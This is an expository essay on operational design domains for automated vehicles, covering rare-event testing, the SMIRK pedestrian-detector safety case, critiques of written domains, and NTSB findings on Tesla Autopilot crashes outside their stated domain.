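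Koopman and Fratrik call their list "almost certainly incomplete" and offer it as a start on a public master list. When they reprinted parts of it on Koopman's blog, in *Event Detection Considerations for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), they asked readers what they had missed. They add that getting every item right would not establish safety, partly because factors that are harmless separately can be dangerous together.

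Such a list may be impossible to finish. Poddey, Brade and colleagues (2019) argue in *On the validation of complex systems operating in open contexts* that a public road has infinitely many characteristics and interactions, and that new ones keep appearing after a product's release. Which ones matter also depends on the vehicle. Metal structures are relevant to a car with radar, while heat radiation may be irrelevant to a car with no sensor that responds to it. A master list could therefore help every developer but still be incomplete for each of them.

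### What bounding gains: an illustration

As an invented example, suppose twelve attributes describe the driving conditions and each can take four values, as illumination might be day, dusk, lit night or unlit night. They form 4¹² = 16,777,216 combinations. A developer who halves the number of values for six attributes, for example by dropping both kinds of night, keeps 4⁶ × 2⁶ = 262,144 combinations, a 64-fold cut. At one simulated minute each, running every combination once would take about 32 years before the cut and 182 days after it. In their conclusions, Koopman and Fratrik describe limited domains as the good news, since many vehicles won't have to deal with every item on the lists.

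But a count of combinations doesn't measure how much driving the developer has excluded. A 64-fold cut in combinations might remove most of the miles a car would drive or hardly any. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, shows why frequency matters with an image classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Its accuracy is 94% on a test set of 900 cats and 100 dogs, and 86% on one of 100 cats and 900 dogs. With cats and dogs in the proportions found in Germany, its accuracy is 90.7%. Wiesbrock therefore wants developers to attach to each combination the probability that it occurs in the domain.

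Overlooking just three attributes with four values each cancels the gain, because they multiply the count by 64 and bring it back to 16,777,216.

In the University of York's *Bounding the open context* (2020), Simon Burton of Bosch advises developers to begin with a restricted set of scenarios and expand it as their confidence grows, but he warns that too many restrictions can add causes of failure. A car that may drive only in good light has to measure the light continuously, and a car with a driver on standby has to hand over control more often, which is risky in itself.

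### Three events on a daylight street

Wiesbrock would keep subdividing a domain until the system's failure rate is about equal for all cases in a class, but he concedes that hardly anyone could do this systematically with realistic resources. The class "residential street, daylight, dry, 20 mph" shows the difficulty because it includes both an empty lane and a lane with a mattress in it.

A plausible ODD for a robotaxi covers town streets inside a mapped area, with speed limits up to 30 mph, in daylight and no more than light rain, among vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. Three things happen there on one sunny afternoon.

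| Event | Stated condition broken | What the developer could add | What the car would then have to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A burst water main floods a lane | None, since it isn't raining | "No water deeper than 10 cm" | Judge the depth of opaque water |
| A mattress falls off a van | None | "No large objects in the lane" | Detect large objects of any kind |
| A carnival parade comes down the high street | None, since the domain allows pedestrians and vehicles | "No processions" | Tell a procession from a crowd of shoppers |

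The ODD limits the conditions in which the car drives, but it doesn't list what the car will find there. A dispatcher can check for daylight with a clock and for the mapped area with a position fix, without understanding the scene. But if the ODD excludes processions, the car has to recognise a procession to know that it has left its domain. An exclusion like this leaves the perception system with the problem that the ODD was supposed to reduce.

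Conditions and contents overlap somewhat. ISO's tree includes flooding as a state of the road surface, and the invented shuttle's third statement excluded it. Domain descriptions also name classes of things on the road, as the shuttle's ninth statement did, and AVSC's guidance on describing a domain has headings for road users and non-static roadside objects. But a class includes all its members, so "pedestrians" covers everyone in the parade, including the people on stilts.

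*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) uses W for everything the system could experience in the world and C for the ODD, which is a part of W. M is the model of the ODD that developers build, and it only approximates C. Night driving is outside the robotaxi's C. The mattress is inside C but, if no training image contained one, probably outside M. Narrowing C excludes more of W, but it doesn't by itself make M a better approximation of what remains.

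A developer could try to close the gap between C and M by training one detector for processions and another for deep water. According to *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026), a learned detector has its own training and assurance problem and would need another ODD. The procession detector, for example, would have to work in certain light and on certain streets, and it would encounter processions its developers hadn't pictured.

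### Koopman's argument about rare events

These surprises matter mainly because a company may not be able to deal with each one as it turns up. In the summary of his position paper *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman says that a heavy-tailed distribution of surprises could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety by driving, failing and fixing. By a heavy tail he means a very large number of events, each so rare that testers will probably never see it, that together pose a risk too large to ignore.

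Suppose there are 1,000 unknown kinds of event and a fleet encounters each kind once per 100 million miles on average. The fleet then meets a surprise of some kind about every 100,000 miles. If its engineers fix 100 of these kinds, after perhaps a hundred incidents, surprises become only a tenth less frequent, and the average interval between them grows to about 111,000 miles.

This fleet would eventually succeed, because after a billion miles it would have met nearly every kind of surprise. Koopman's *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018), presented at a NASA workshop, gives figures that show when even that much driving is not enough. He compares two worlds in which a vehicle meets an unsafe surprise every million miles.

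| | Few kinds | Many kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of surprise | 100 | 100,000 |
| Average miles between meetings with any one kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Miles between surprises before testing | 1 million | 1 million |
| Kinds met in 1 billion test miles | Nearly all, about ten times each | About 1% |
| Miles between surprises after fixing those kinds | Almost none left | 1.01 million |

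Koopman estimates that a billion miles of testing equals about 25 round trips on every road in the world. In the case with many kinds, that much testing followed by perfect repairs would improve the vehicle by about 1%.

A company that records only how often surprises happen can't tell the two worlds apart, but it could if it also counted repeats, meaning surprises of a kind its engineers had seen before. Of the thousand surprises in a billion miles, nearly all would be repeats if there were few kinds, but only about five would be if there were many.

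Both Koopman's tables and the illustration assume that all kinds are equally common. Real kinds surely differ in frequency, and a fleet will meet the common ones first, so early fixes probably help by more than a tenth and later ones by less. Fixes can also fail. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* (2026), Koopman says that retraining on a troublesome case might not fix it, and suspects that end-to-end machine learning is part of the reason.

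Evidence about the shape of the tail is thin. Koopman's 2018 slide on the subject has a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution". *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) describes the distribution inside an ODD as long-tailed and "potentially" heavy-tailed, and considers it impossible to anticipate all the rare cases. It also notes that not every rare case is difficult, even if the network never saw it during development. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, report that a power law with one or two parameters fits the unpredictable part of both human and automated driving, especially at the extremes. That helps a company estimate how often drivers do extreme versions of familiar things, but not how many kinds of event nobody has seen.

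Koopman's 2026 essay makes the argument harder to test. Koopman defines an edge case as anything under-represented in the training data and says that a vehicle that makes a mistake without an equipment defect has "by definition" met one, so no failure could count against the theory. The 2018 version is easier to test because it concerns the rate and variety of unsafe surprises, which can both be measured.

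The essay's examples are stronger than its definition. Many surprises are new combinations of ordinary things. If a pedestrian rests a hand on the pole of a stop sign, the car should stop, let the person cross and drive on. If a construction worker holds a pole with a stop sign on it, the car should stay stopped until the worker turns the sign to "slow". Any reasonable training set contains pedestrians, poles and stop signs, and both scenes fall within the same ODD.

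Bounding the domain shortens the tail. If half of the 1,000 kinds occur only at night or on motorways, a daylight town service avoids them and meets a surprise every 200,000 miles instead of every 100,000. The gain will be smaller if the remaining kinds become more frequent, and some will, because a car that drives only on town streets meets more parades per mile than one that also uses motorways.

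### Enclosed sites

The airport shuttles that SAE International cites run behind barriers, so they encounter almost none of this. They don't meet fallen mattresses or carnivals, so they are a counterexample to any general argument from rare events.

The barriers do this by physically keeping things out, including things nobody thought of, so a fenced guideway doesn't need a written rule excluding processions. A geofence restricts only the vehicle, and everyone else can still enter the area, which is why Poddey and colleagues count passenger shuttles in public places among the systems in an open context.

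Railways, ports, mines and military bases lie between the two. Wiesbrock models the domain of an automated train and finds the clearance gauge, the space close to the track, easier to describe than a road. His model still has to include signals, weather, roads that cross the track and the vehicles on them, and he also wants statistical tests of the obstacle detector. According to *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021), vehicles must cope with unknown conditions even in simple environments, and the chance of meeting them rises considerably in urban traffic. Controlling access to a port would keep out a parade, for example, but a load could still slide off a lorry inside.

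### Stopping for what the car cannot explain

Stopping for anything unfamiliar and asking a remote assistant could spare a robotaxi from having to identify a mattress, but only if the software has low confidence when it is wrong, as with the empty bag in J3016's example. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2024) regard recognising the limit as harder than stopping safely. If the training data contain too few people in yellow clothing, the system may fail to identify a construction worker in yellow as a person. In his 2026 essay, Koopman calls knowing when to ask "far from a solved problem".

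Stopping can also do harm. Koopman and Widen report that San Francisco's emergency responders recorded at least 55 cases of robotaxis interfering with their work, which the fire department later raised to 74. Nobody showed definitively that any of these hurt a person, but the stopped cars delayed crews and took up their attention. In December 2025 robotaxis blocked roads in the city during a power cut, and Fortune (2025) reported concern that they might have impeded firefighters and police on emergency calls. A power cut affects many cars at once, so pauses that would be harmless for one vehicle obstruct roads across a district, and many vehicles may call for help at the same time.

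The vehicle must also correctly assess its surroundings before it moves again. In one case Koopman and Widen describe, another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi, which braked hard, hit the pedestrian and stopped. Pulling over is normally the cautious thing to do, but the robotaxi had lost track of the pedestrian and dragged them underneath as it moved to the side of the road.

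According to *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving* (2025), temporary changes to the road and moving objects limit automated systems most, and remote drivers cope with them better. But remote driving needs a stable network, which restricts its domain to separate areas with good coverage. Koopman and Widen mention a group of robotaxis that stopped after a nearby concert, on a different street, overloaded the mobile network. Using remote drivers to handle unlisted events therefore adds a new condition, connectivity, which an unlisted event can also break.

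### Avoiding what the car cannot name

A driver will steer round a large pale shape in the lane before recognising it as a mattress. Koopman's 2018 slides describe a design based on the same idea. A "doer", which may be a machine-learning system that nobody fully trusts, drives the vehicle. A much simpler "checker", written as conventional software to a higher safety standard, triggers a safe response when the vehicle enters a region that its engineers have marked unsafe. The checker needs only an obstacle's location, not its identity. Burton describes a related approach from the company Mobileye, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which sets formal rules for acceptable trajectories instead of listing scenarios.

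The mattress is the easy case for this design because it is solid and sticks up from the road, and a car at 25 mph on dry asphalt can stop for it. But if the checker treats every detected shape as solid, the car will also brake for the falling leaves and dust clouds on Koopman and Fratrik's list. The checker could miss the flooded lane because nothing sticks up. A car could also avoid touching anyone in the parade and still end up in the middle of it.

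Avoidance also requires prediction, which depends partly on knowing what a thing is. Koopman and Fratrik remark that, unlike bushes, pedestrians tend to walk into the roadway. A system may correctly classify the yellow tape round an emergency scene as a flimsy strip of plastic that poses no threat in a collision, and wrongly drive through it. Koopman and Widen note that robotaxis have dragged barrier tape and downed power lines along the street.

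The checker also gets its obstacle positions from the vehicle's perception. Koopman acknowledged this in 2018 on a slide that matches parts of a vehicle's software to ways of validating them. He put traditional software validation beside the interface to the vehicle, run-time safety envelopes beside the randomised and heuristic algorithms, and three question marks beside machine learning.

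## SMIRK: a written domain used in place of a specification for a pedestrian detector

A group of Swedish researchers and engineering companies worked through the whole validation of one small machine-learning component. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes an emergency-braking system with a learned pedestrian detector. The group published the system's software and data, and the full safety argument for the detector. They made the ODD as small as they could so that they could complete the argument.

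SMIRK exists only in a simulator, and its developers warn that nobody should use it in a real vehicle. It is a Level 1 system that can brake but not steer. A simulated radar tracks objects ahead and estimates the time to collision. When that falls below four seconds, SMIRK passes the latest camera image to YOLOv5, an open-source neural network that draws a box around each pedestrian it detects. A second network then checks whether the boxed part of the image resembles the training data, and a few hand-written rules reject implausible detections, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. If the detection passes, SMIRK brakes with full force.

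### A country road with one pedestrian

Borg and colleagues summarise the ODD under four headings. The full version, based on a 2018 taxonomy from NHTSA, is longer.

- **Road:** single-lane rural asphalt with clear markings, a gravel shoulder and open green fields.
- **Operation:** up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic.
- **Objects:** none except at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a constant direction at a constant speed below 15 km/h.
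- **Environment:** clear daytime weather, overhead sun, headlights off and clean sensors.

This domain avoids many of the difficulties of defining a pedestrian because it contains no buses with pictures of people on them and no parked cars that could hide someone's legs.

The domain summary does not fully match SMIRK's requirements or data specification. On a plain reading, the summary covers a man who has fallen in the road, because he is a stationary pedestrian. But the requirements cover only upright poses, and Borg and colleagues say that SMIRK is not designed for people sitting or lying on the road. The summary also excludes every object other than the pedestrian, yet the data specification allows boxes, cones, pyramids, spheres and cylinders to appear. Testers need such objects to find out whether SMIRK brakes for things that are not people.

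### From the domain to the detector

SMIRK's safety argument follows AMLAS, a method from the University of York. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) explains how to build a safety case, meaning a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a learned component is safe for a given use in a given environment. Its six stages cover scope, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment.

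Hawkins and colleagues warn of a "semantic gap" between what people intend a component to do and the requirements they can write down. Developers often find it convenient to treat the requirements as implicit in the training data. This works badly for accidents, because they are rare and developers still have to show, against concrete requirements, that the system controls the risk.

SMIRK's top-level requirement is to brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. A hazard workshop identified two ways the system could violate it. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, which could easily be fatal, although the driver can still brake. Or it might brake for something else, which the developers call ghost braking. They rated this as slightly less severe but almost impossible for the driver to counteract.

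Each hazard became a requirement on the detector. For the "if", the detector must identify pedestrians in all valid scenarios once the time to collision is below four seconds. For the "only if", it must reject false positives that do not resemble the training data. The second requirement is defined by the training data because nobody wrote a description of everything that isn't a pedestrian. Read literally, it doesn't cover a shop mannequin, which may closely resemble that data.

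The ODD's speed limit helps explain the detector's required range. At 70 km/h a car covers about 78 metres in four seconds, and most of the performance requirements apply within 80 metres. The car needs about 28 metres to stop on dry asphalt, so it has plenty of room to stop if it detects a pedestrian four seconds away.

The numerical requirements include an accuracy of 93% within 80 metres, at most 7% missed pedestrians within 50 metres, and false positives in at most 0.1% of images. The detector must also place a pedestrian within 50 centimetres of the true position. Borg and colleagues took the 93% figure, which the ODD does not imply, from an example in the AMLAS guidance about a car approaching a pedestrian crossing, and then checked by experiment that it suited SMIRK.

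### From the detector to the data

The developers wrote 20 requirements for the images, under AMLAS's headings of relevance, completeness, balance and accuracy. Many follow directly from the ODD. Every image must show a road like those in the domain, and no image may contain more than one pedestrian. The pedestrians' speeds must range from 0 to 15 km/h. Other requirements come from the detector's task, such as distances from 10 to 100 metres and bounding boxes at most 10% larger than the person.

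They based the range of pedestrians on the simulator's catalogue of figures, which supplied three women and three men in various clothes, a boy and a male construction worker. Each figure crossed the road or walked along it in 616 combinations of speed, angle, distance and position, making 4,928 scenarios. Another 100 scenarios showed the five geometric shapes crossing. The images and their annotations came to about 185 GB.

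The generated data include no stationary pedestrians, although the written requirements call for them, because the scripts list only walking speeds of 1, 2, 3 and 4 metres per second.

| What the developers had to settle | How they settled it |
|---|---|
| Road, light, weather, speeds and number of people | The ODD |
| When to start checking for a pedestrian | A four-second threshold from an earlier research system, checked against braking distances |
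| Who counts as a pedestrian | Eight example figures, in upright poses |
| What does not count | Five example shapes |
| When a detection is correct | The predicted and true boxes share at least half of their combined area |
| How many errors are acceptable | Rates adapted from earlier work |

The ODD described the operating conditions, but the developers still had to use examples to convey what a pedestrian is and error rates to express detection quality.

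SMIRK's developers divided the figures among three data sets so that the network would not be tested on people it had already seen. The development set had two men, one woman and the cylinder. An internal test set had another man and woman, with the sphere and the cone. The third woman, the boy, the construction worker, the cube and the pyramid were kept for verification by engineers who had not built the model.

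### What the detector got right and wrong

The verification data contain 158,066 images within 80 metres. The guard in the last column is the second network, which rejects inputs unlike the training data (out-of-distribution inputs).

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | Detector with guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
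| False positives per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Runs of five frames with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% as written, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The accuracy figure understates the detector's performance. Its denominator includes images that show only a shape, so even a perfect detector would have scored 96.3%.

The false-positive result is more relevant to the open world. The network gives each box a confidence score, and the developers chose a cut-off that kept false positives to 0.1% of images in the development data. On the internal test data, the rate within 80 metres was 0.42%, and twice as many of the errors involved cones as spheres. Neither shape was in the training data. The light, road and weather were the same, so one unfamiliar object was enough to break the requirement in a nearly empty domain.

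Some false positives would not have caused ghost braking. If the network finds a child but draws the box too small, the detection counts as a false positive, although braking would be correct. On the verification data, the errors were split about equally between pyramids and children.

The guard is an autoencoder, a network trained to compress an image and rebuild it. It rebuilds familiar images better than unfamiliar ones, so a large error marks an input as unfamiliar. It rejected every shape within 80 metres, but SMIRK switches it off for objects closer than 10 metres, where its results were unreliable.

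The guard also rejected people. On the verification data, within 80 metres, it removed 307 false positives and 2,762 correct detections, about nine for each false positive. Of the lost detections, 2,546 were of the construction worker, the only adult man in that set. The detector alone had missed him in 54 images, and with the guard the system missed him in 2,600. The ODD's population includes him, but the training data did not.

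Once the guard has rejected an object, SMIRK permanently treats it as an anomaly and leaves the braking to the driver. This fits the hazard analysis, which rated a missed pedestrian as easier for a driver to handle than ghost braking, but it depends on the driver watching the road.

Under the written requirement, 99% of five-frame sequences must be free of repeated misses, but the tests allowed 3% to fail. With the guard, 2.3% failed, which is within the limit used in testing but above the 1% that the written requirement allows. Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK met all requirements.

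They then tested the complete system in 25 scenarios with a pedestrian and 13 with a shape. It never braked for a shape, and it began braking for every pedestrian in the first possible frame. The car still hit two pedestrians. One started 20 metres away and ran towards the car, which was travelling at 16 metres per second and had barely slowed when it hit. No condition in the ODD limits how close a pedestrian may be when the danger begins.

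### How far the simulator carries over

Nothing appears on the road in the simulator unless a developer puts it there. Borg and colleagues call this a weakness because their examples of non-pedestrians had very little variety. They had to add cylinders to the training images before the network could tell people from basic shapes. They write that how to specify such negative examples for simulated data is an open question. Cameras on a real road record a far greater variety of objects without anyone listing them, but the developers would not control which ones.

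They also gave every pedestrian the same radar signature and every shape another, simplistic one, so the radar results might differ with realistic objects.

Even so, the safety case was large. The developers produced all 34 documents or data sets that AMLAS calls for, covering one component on one empty road. The industrial partners were very reluctant to put their names to anything that might suggest liability, so the published record largely omits who did what. The safety case shows how to connect a domain to evidence, but not that a detector built this way would be safe on a real country road.

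### Deriving data requirements in practice

SMIRK's developers wrote the domain before anything else. Carmakers and suppliers don't agree on that order. One person Heyn and colleagues interviewed starts with a use case, explores where it happens, and derives the ODD from the results. Another starts with a provisional ODD, keeps only the use cases that fit, and widens the domain as the team learns what the system can do.

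The interviewees also said that engineers make assumptions about the context, for example that some measured quantity behaves linearly, without recording them as assumptions. The function developers, who build the software, often have no part in defining the context and may misread it later. SMIRK's rule about upright poses could get lost this way. It was in the requirements, but someone working only from the summarised ODD would not know of it. A small team with shared documents can avoid this problem more easily.

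*Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025) modifies the V-model, a development scheme that pairs each design stage with a test stage, to make the step from domain to data more systematic. It adds a "data design domain", which sets requirements for simulated and real data according to an ODD written for the data. The requirements cover speeds, traffic densities, times of day, changing environmental conditions, pedestrians and corner cases.

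*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) requires developers to sample data from a well-defined and validated ODD. It also requires each input the component receives in use to be consistent with the defined input space ("in-ODD") and with the intended function as represented by the training process ("in-distribution"). A night-time photograph would not be in-ODD for SMIRK. If one accepts that cones may appear on its road, an image of a cone is in-ODD but not in-distribution.

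The proportions of the data matter as well as its range. SMIRK's 25 pedestrian scenarios were chosen from 2,430 possible combinations so that every pair of values occurs together at least once. Wiesbrock's point about frequency applies to combinatorial tests like this, so avoiding 23 of 25 collisions does not mean that SMIRK would avoid 92% of them on the road. In Wiesbrock's method, experts estimate how often each attribute occurs and how attributes depend on one another, and an algorithm computes the joint probabilities. Developers can use these to check the balance of a training set.

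They must still decide what the data should be in proportion to. Borg and colleagues compared their pedestrians with Swedish figures.

| | Swedish population | People in accidents | People killed | SMIRK's data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 0 to 19 | 23% | 27% | 12% | 12.5% |
| Adult men | 39% | 31% | 57% | 50% |
| Adult women | 38% | 42% | 31% | 37.5% |

SMIRK's developers aimed to match their data set to the mix of pedestrians killed, then raised the share of women to reduce a possible bias. The ODD also allows a data set with twice as many children, which someone who wanted to prevent injuries as well as deaths could defend.

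Other researchers reverse the procedure and obtain the domain from the data. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* describes a method that takes recorded operating conditions, such as combinations of speed and altitude, as anchor points. A new condition receives an affinity αᵢ between 0 and 1 for each anchor, which falls with distance, and the method combines them:

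α = 1 − (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂) … (1 − α_N)

With two anchors and affinities of 0.5 and 0.4, the result is 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. The condition is inside the domain if α reaches a threshold calibrated on held-out data. If a sample known to be outside scores too high, the method shrinks the region around the anchors responsible. The method can capture dependencies between conditions that experts find almost impossible to write down. But the domain it produces describes where people collected data, in the quantities they chose to measure, and a network can still fail inside it.

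### Ryan and McDermid's objection

Philippa Ryan and John McDermid, from the same university as AMLAS, make a stronger criticism of written domains in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* (2024). They argue that a neural network has its own operating domain, which consists of arrays of numbers and differs fundamentally from the domain that people describe in words. Engineers can build a pump for a range of temperatures and check the range with a thermometer, but a network trained for "clear daytime weather" has no such range, because it computes on pixel values and has no concept of weather.

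In their first example, a version of YOLOv5 labelled street art on a building as a bus. SMIRK uses the same type of network, although its developers trained theirs from scratch and only on pedestrians. Their other example is the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an automated test vehicle killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle. The software kept changing its classification of her and losing information about her path.

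In their view, more detail in the written domain, more edge cases and more training data will "at best" fill a few more gaps, perhaps with effort out of proportion to the benefit. They add that this may create false confidence, since readers of a tidy ODD may believe it describes where the network works.

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) supports part of this. It observes that the limits of a whole system's ODD do not always match the limits of the data relevant to its learned parts.

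SMIRK's results give the objection some support. To a person, the construction worker is an ordinary case, an adult walking on a clear day. Yet the guard rejected him in about 3.7% of his images, which nothing in the ODD would lead a reader to expect.

Ryan and McDermid propose keeping the written domain for designing the system, then examining the trained network to find its actual domain. Engineers would compare the two, describe the gaps, and decide for each whether something elsewhere in the vehicle could compensate. They would retrain the network only if a gap posed a severe risk and they had no better remedy. The vehicle would then monitor the limits of the network's actual domain, because conditions that make it hard for people to see, such as fog and rain, may not impair the network.

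The proposal is two pages long and contains no experiment. The authors expect it to be difficult to translate a network's internal representation into terms that a safety engineer can use. Each retraining might also shift the network's domain and require changes to the safety measures built around it. They are "unsure how feasible such an approach would be" but argue that the possible benefits justify research.

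### What a defender of written domains can answer

The objection is strongest against people who treat an ODD as evidence that a detector works. Under J3016, an ODD only describes the conditions a feature is designed for, and testing the network is a separate step in AMLAS. A defender can therefore accept that the two domains differ and argue that the written one determines where to look for the differences. Ryan and McDermid also need a written domain for this, because without one their interrogation would have no limits.

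Parts of a written domain also have nothing to do with perception. Ice lengthens the braking distance however well the network detects pedestrians, and studying the network would not reveal this. Drivers, regulators and town councils must be able to read the limits, and they could not use a region in a space of pixel values.

SMIRK also shows that testers who start from a written domain can find some of the gaps. SMIRK's testers divided the images into groups, such as running pedestrians, children and people at the edge of the picture. With the guard, the system missed 22% of the people at the edge, compared with 3.5% of all pedestrians. Because this group made up only 0.5% of the images, its high miss rate barely affected the overall rates.

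But this answer is only partial, because people chose those groups. Testing by age or walking speed will find weaknesses related to those traits, though it could miss one that depends on a combination of texture and contrast that nobody has a name for. Ryan and McDermid's proposal is aimed at weaknesses of that kind.

The disagreement therefore depends on whether engineers can turn what they find into conditions the vehicle can check. Suppose interrogation showed that a detector fails when a person's clothes match the field behind them. An engineer could add "no pedestrians of low contrast" to the ODD but, as with processions, the car could enforce the exclusion only by detecting the person it had missed. A second kind of sensor, such as a thermal camera, would do more to protect that pedestrian than a narrower domain.

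## Tesla Autopilot: limits that were stated but not enforced

SMIRK's developers chose every road it drove on, but people who own a car with a driver-assistance feature choose where to use it. Tesla's Autopilot combines cruise control that slows for a vehicle ahead with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. With both switched on, it is a Level 2 system, so the driver has to watch the road the whole time. Tesla's owner's manual described the roads that suited Autopilot, but the software also let drivers use it on others. Two drivers who did so died in nearly identical crashes in Florida, in 2016 and 2019.

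### Williston, 2016

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents and can recommend changes but not order them. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) reconstructs the earlier crash, largely from data stored in the car.

On 7 May 2016 a man was driving a Tesla Model S east on US-27A, a rural highway near Williston with two lanes each way and a wide grass median. Side roads and driveways join the highway, so it is not a limited-access road, which traffic can enter and leave only by ramps. At 4:36 p.m. a lorry coming the other way turned left across his lanes without giving way. The car hit the side of the trailer at 74 mph, in a 65 mph zone, and went underneath. The impact tore off the car's roof and killed its driver.

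The road was straight, and each driver could have had up to 10.4 seconds to notice the other. The Tesla driver neither braked nor steered. His last action was to raise the cruise speed to 74 mph, 1 minute 51 seconds before the crash. Autopilot had been active for 37 of the trip's 41 minutes and had sensed his hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. The dashboard displayed seven messages to hold the wheel, and a chime followed six of them. A touch on the wheel was enough to restart the sequence. Investigators could not determine why he was inattentive.

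The car's records contain no sign that its software identified the lorry as either a moving or a stationary object. Tesla had designed the emergency braking for vehicles ahead in the same lane, and the NTSB concluded that the design did not cover a lorry crossing the car's path.

The manual could have been clearer about where to use Autosteer. Its ten pages on driver assistance contained 16 warnings, one of which limited Autosteer to "highways and limited-access roads". US-27A is a highway in the everyday sense, so a driver who read only that page could have thought it suitable. The next page referred to highways "where access is limited by entry and exit ramps", which excludes US-27A.

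The car also had information about the road from its satellite position, commercial map data, and a camera that read speed signs. Earlier in the trip the driver had used State Road 24, which has one lane each way and no central divider. The software classed that road as "non-preferred" and capped the car's speed at 5 mph above the limit. It classed US-27A as "preferred" and would have allowed up to 90 mph. The NTSB calls limits like the speed cap hard constraints, because the software imposes them, and calls the cautions in the manual soft constraints. Tesla set a hard constraint on speed for each type of road, but only a soft constraint on which roads drivers could use.

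Tesla's map category also differed from the one in its manual. Restricting Autopilot to preferred roads would have blocked it on State Road 24 but still allowed it on US-27A, where the man died. A location-based limit has to use the same definition of a suitable road as the written domain.

After Tesla updated the software in September 2016, drivers traveling above 45 mph got the first warning after two minutes without hands on the wheel, or three minutes if they were following another vehicle. Previously it had taken up to five minutes. Three sets of warnings would disable Autosteer for an hour or until the driver restarted the car. The update also made the timing of warnings depend on whether the road was preferred, but drivers could still use Autopilot on any road with adequate lane markings.

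### Delray Beach, 2019

The later crash killed a commuter on a road he drove every day. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*, he was heading south on US 441 in a Tesla Model 3 at 6:17 am on 1 March 2019, shortly before dawn. The road has two lanes each way and an earth median. In the five miles around the crash site, 34 side roads and driveways join it, and vehicles can cross the median at 17 gaps.

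He switched on the cruise control 12.3 seconds before the impact, at 69 mph, which was 14 mph above the limit. He switched on Autosteer 2.4 seconds later. A lorry leaving a farm slowed at a stop sign but did not stop, and crossed in front of him at about 11 mph. Neither he nor the car braked, and the car went under the trailer.

At 69 mph a car travels about 31 metres per second and needs about 69 metres to stop on dry asphalt once the brakes engage, by the formula used earlier for the 25 mph car. Security video shows the lorry starting to cross after another car had passed, at most four seconds before the impact, when the Tesla was no more than about 123 metres away. A driver would have had under two seconds to brake in time to stop. But the lorry was in view before it pulled out, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have seen it in time to take evasive action.

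Autopilot did not detect the driver's hands on the wheel in the last 7.7 seconds before the crash. It gave no warning, because at that speed the first warning came after about 25 seconds. The driver had switched on Autosteer less than ten seconds before the crash, so even a much shorter delay might not have helped him. A location check would have refused Autosteer when he tried to switch it on. He would then have had to steer, though nobody can know whether he would have watched the road.

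Tesla told investigators that the camera software had not consistently detected and tracked the lorry. Emergency braking required the camera and the radar to agree on an object, and they never did. Tesla also said that it had not designed the forward-collision warning or the emergency braking to handle crossing traffic or prevent high-speed crashes.

By then, Tesla's published conditions specified limited-access highways with no cross traffic and clear lane markings. They excluded city streets, winding roads with sharp curves, and weather with poor visibility. The NTSB found that US 441 was "clearly outside" this ODD.

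### The recommendation and the replies

After Williston, the NTSB argued that an ODD matters as much for Level 2 as for higher levels. A Level 2 system has more design limitations and relies on a driver to compensate for them, although research had found that people are poor at monitoring automation. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, had already told the road safety agency NHTSA that driving automation should enforce its own ODD instead of relying on users to stay within it.

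The NTSB recommended that six carmakers (Volkswagen, BMW, Nissan, Mercedes-Benz, Volvo and Tesla) add safeguards that limit Level 2 systems to the conditions they were designed for. It also asked them to find better ways of sensing whether a driver is engaged, since a driver can keep a hand on the wheel while looking elsewhere. It asked NHTSA to develop a method for verifying that carmakers had added the safeguards limiting the conditions of use.

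By January 2020, the NTSB had rated the other five carmakers' replies acceptable, while Tesla had not officially responded. NHTSA replied that it had "no current plans" to develop such a method. It said it would use its powers if it found a safety-related defect trend in a system's design or performance, or incidents in which a system did not perform as designed. The NTSB rated this reply unacceptable.

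Checking whether a system performs as designed is a weak test for a feature used outside its domain. NHTSA had closed its own inquiry into the Williston crash in January 2017 without identifying a defect. It noted that carmakers had not designed emergency braking systems through the 2016 model year to brake for crossing vehicles. On that reasoning, a system that misses a crossing lorry has performed as designed, even on a road with 34 side entrances in five miles. A regulator looking for malfunctions would find nothing wrong with the braking, although the car had let its owner use Autosteer where such lorries were common.

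The NTSB gave the probable cause of both crashes as the lorry driver's failure to yield, combined with the car driver's inattention. Its Delray Beach report added that Tesla's failure to limit Autopilot to the conditions it was meant for, and NHTSA's failure to develop a way to check such limits, contributed to the crash. The NTSB had not named these failures in those terms after Williston.

### Who chooses the road

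According to the NTSB, Tesla told investigators examining another crash, in Mountain View, California, that ODD limits "are not applicable for Level 2 driver assist systems" because the driver determines the acceptable operating environment. Tesla said Autopilot was safe on divided and undivided roads as long as the driver remained attentive and ready to take control.

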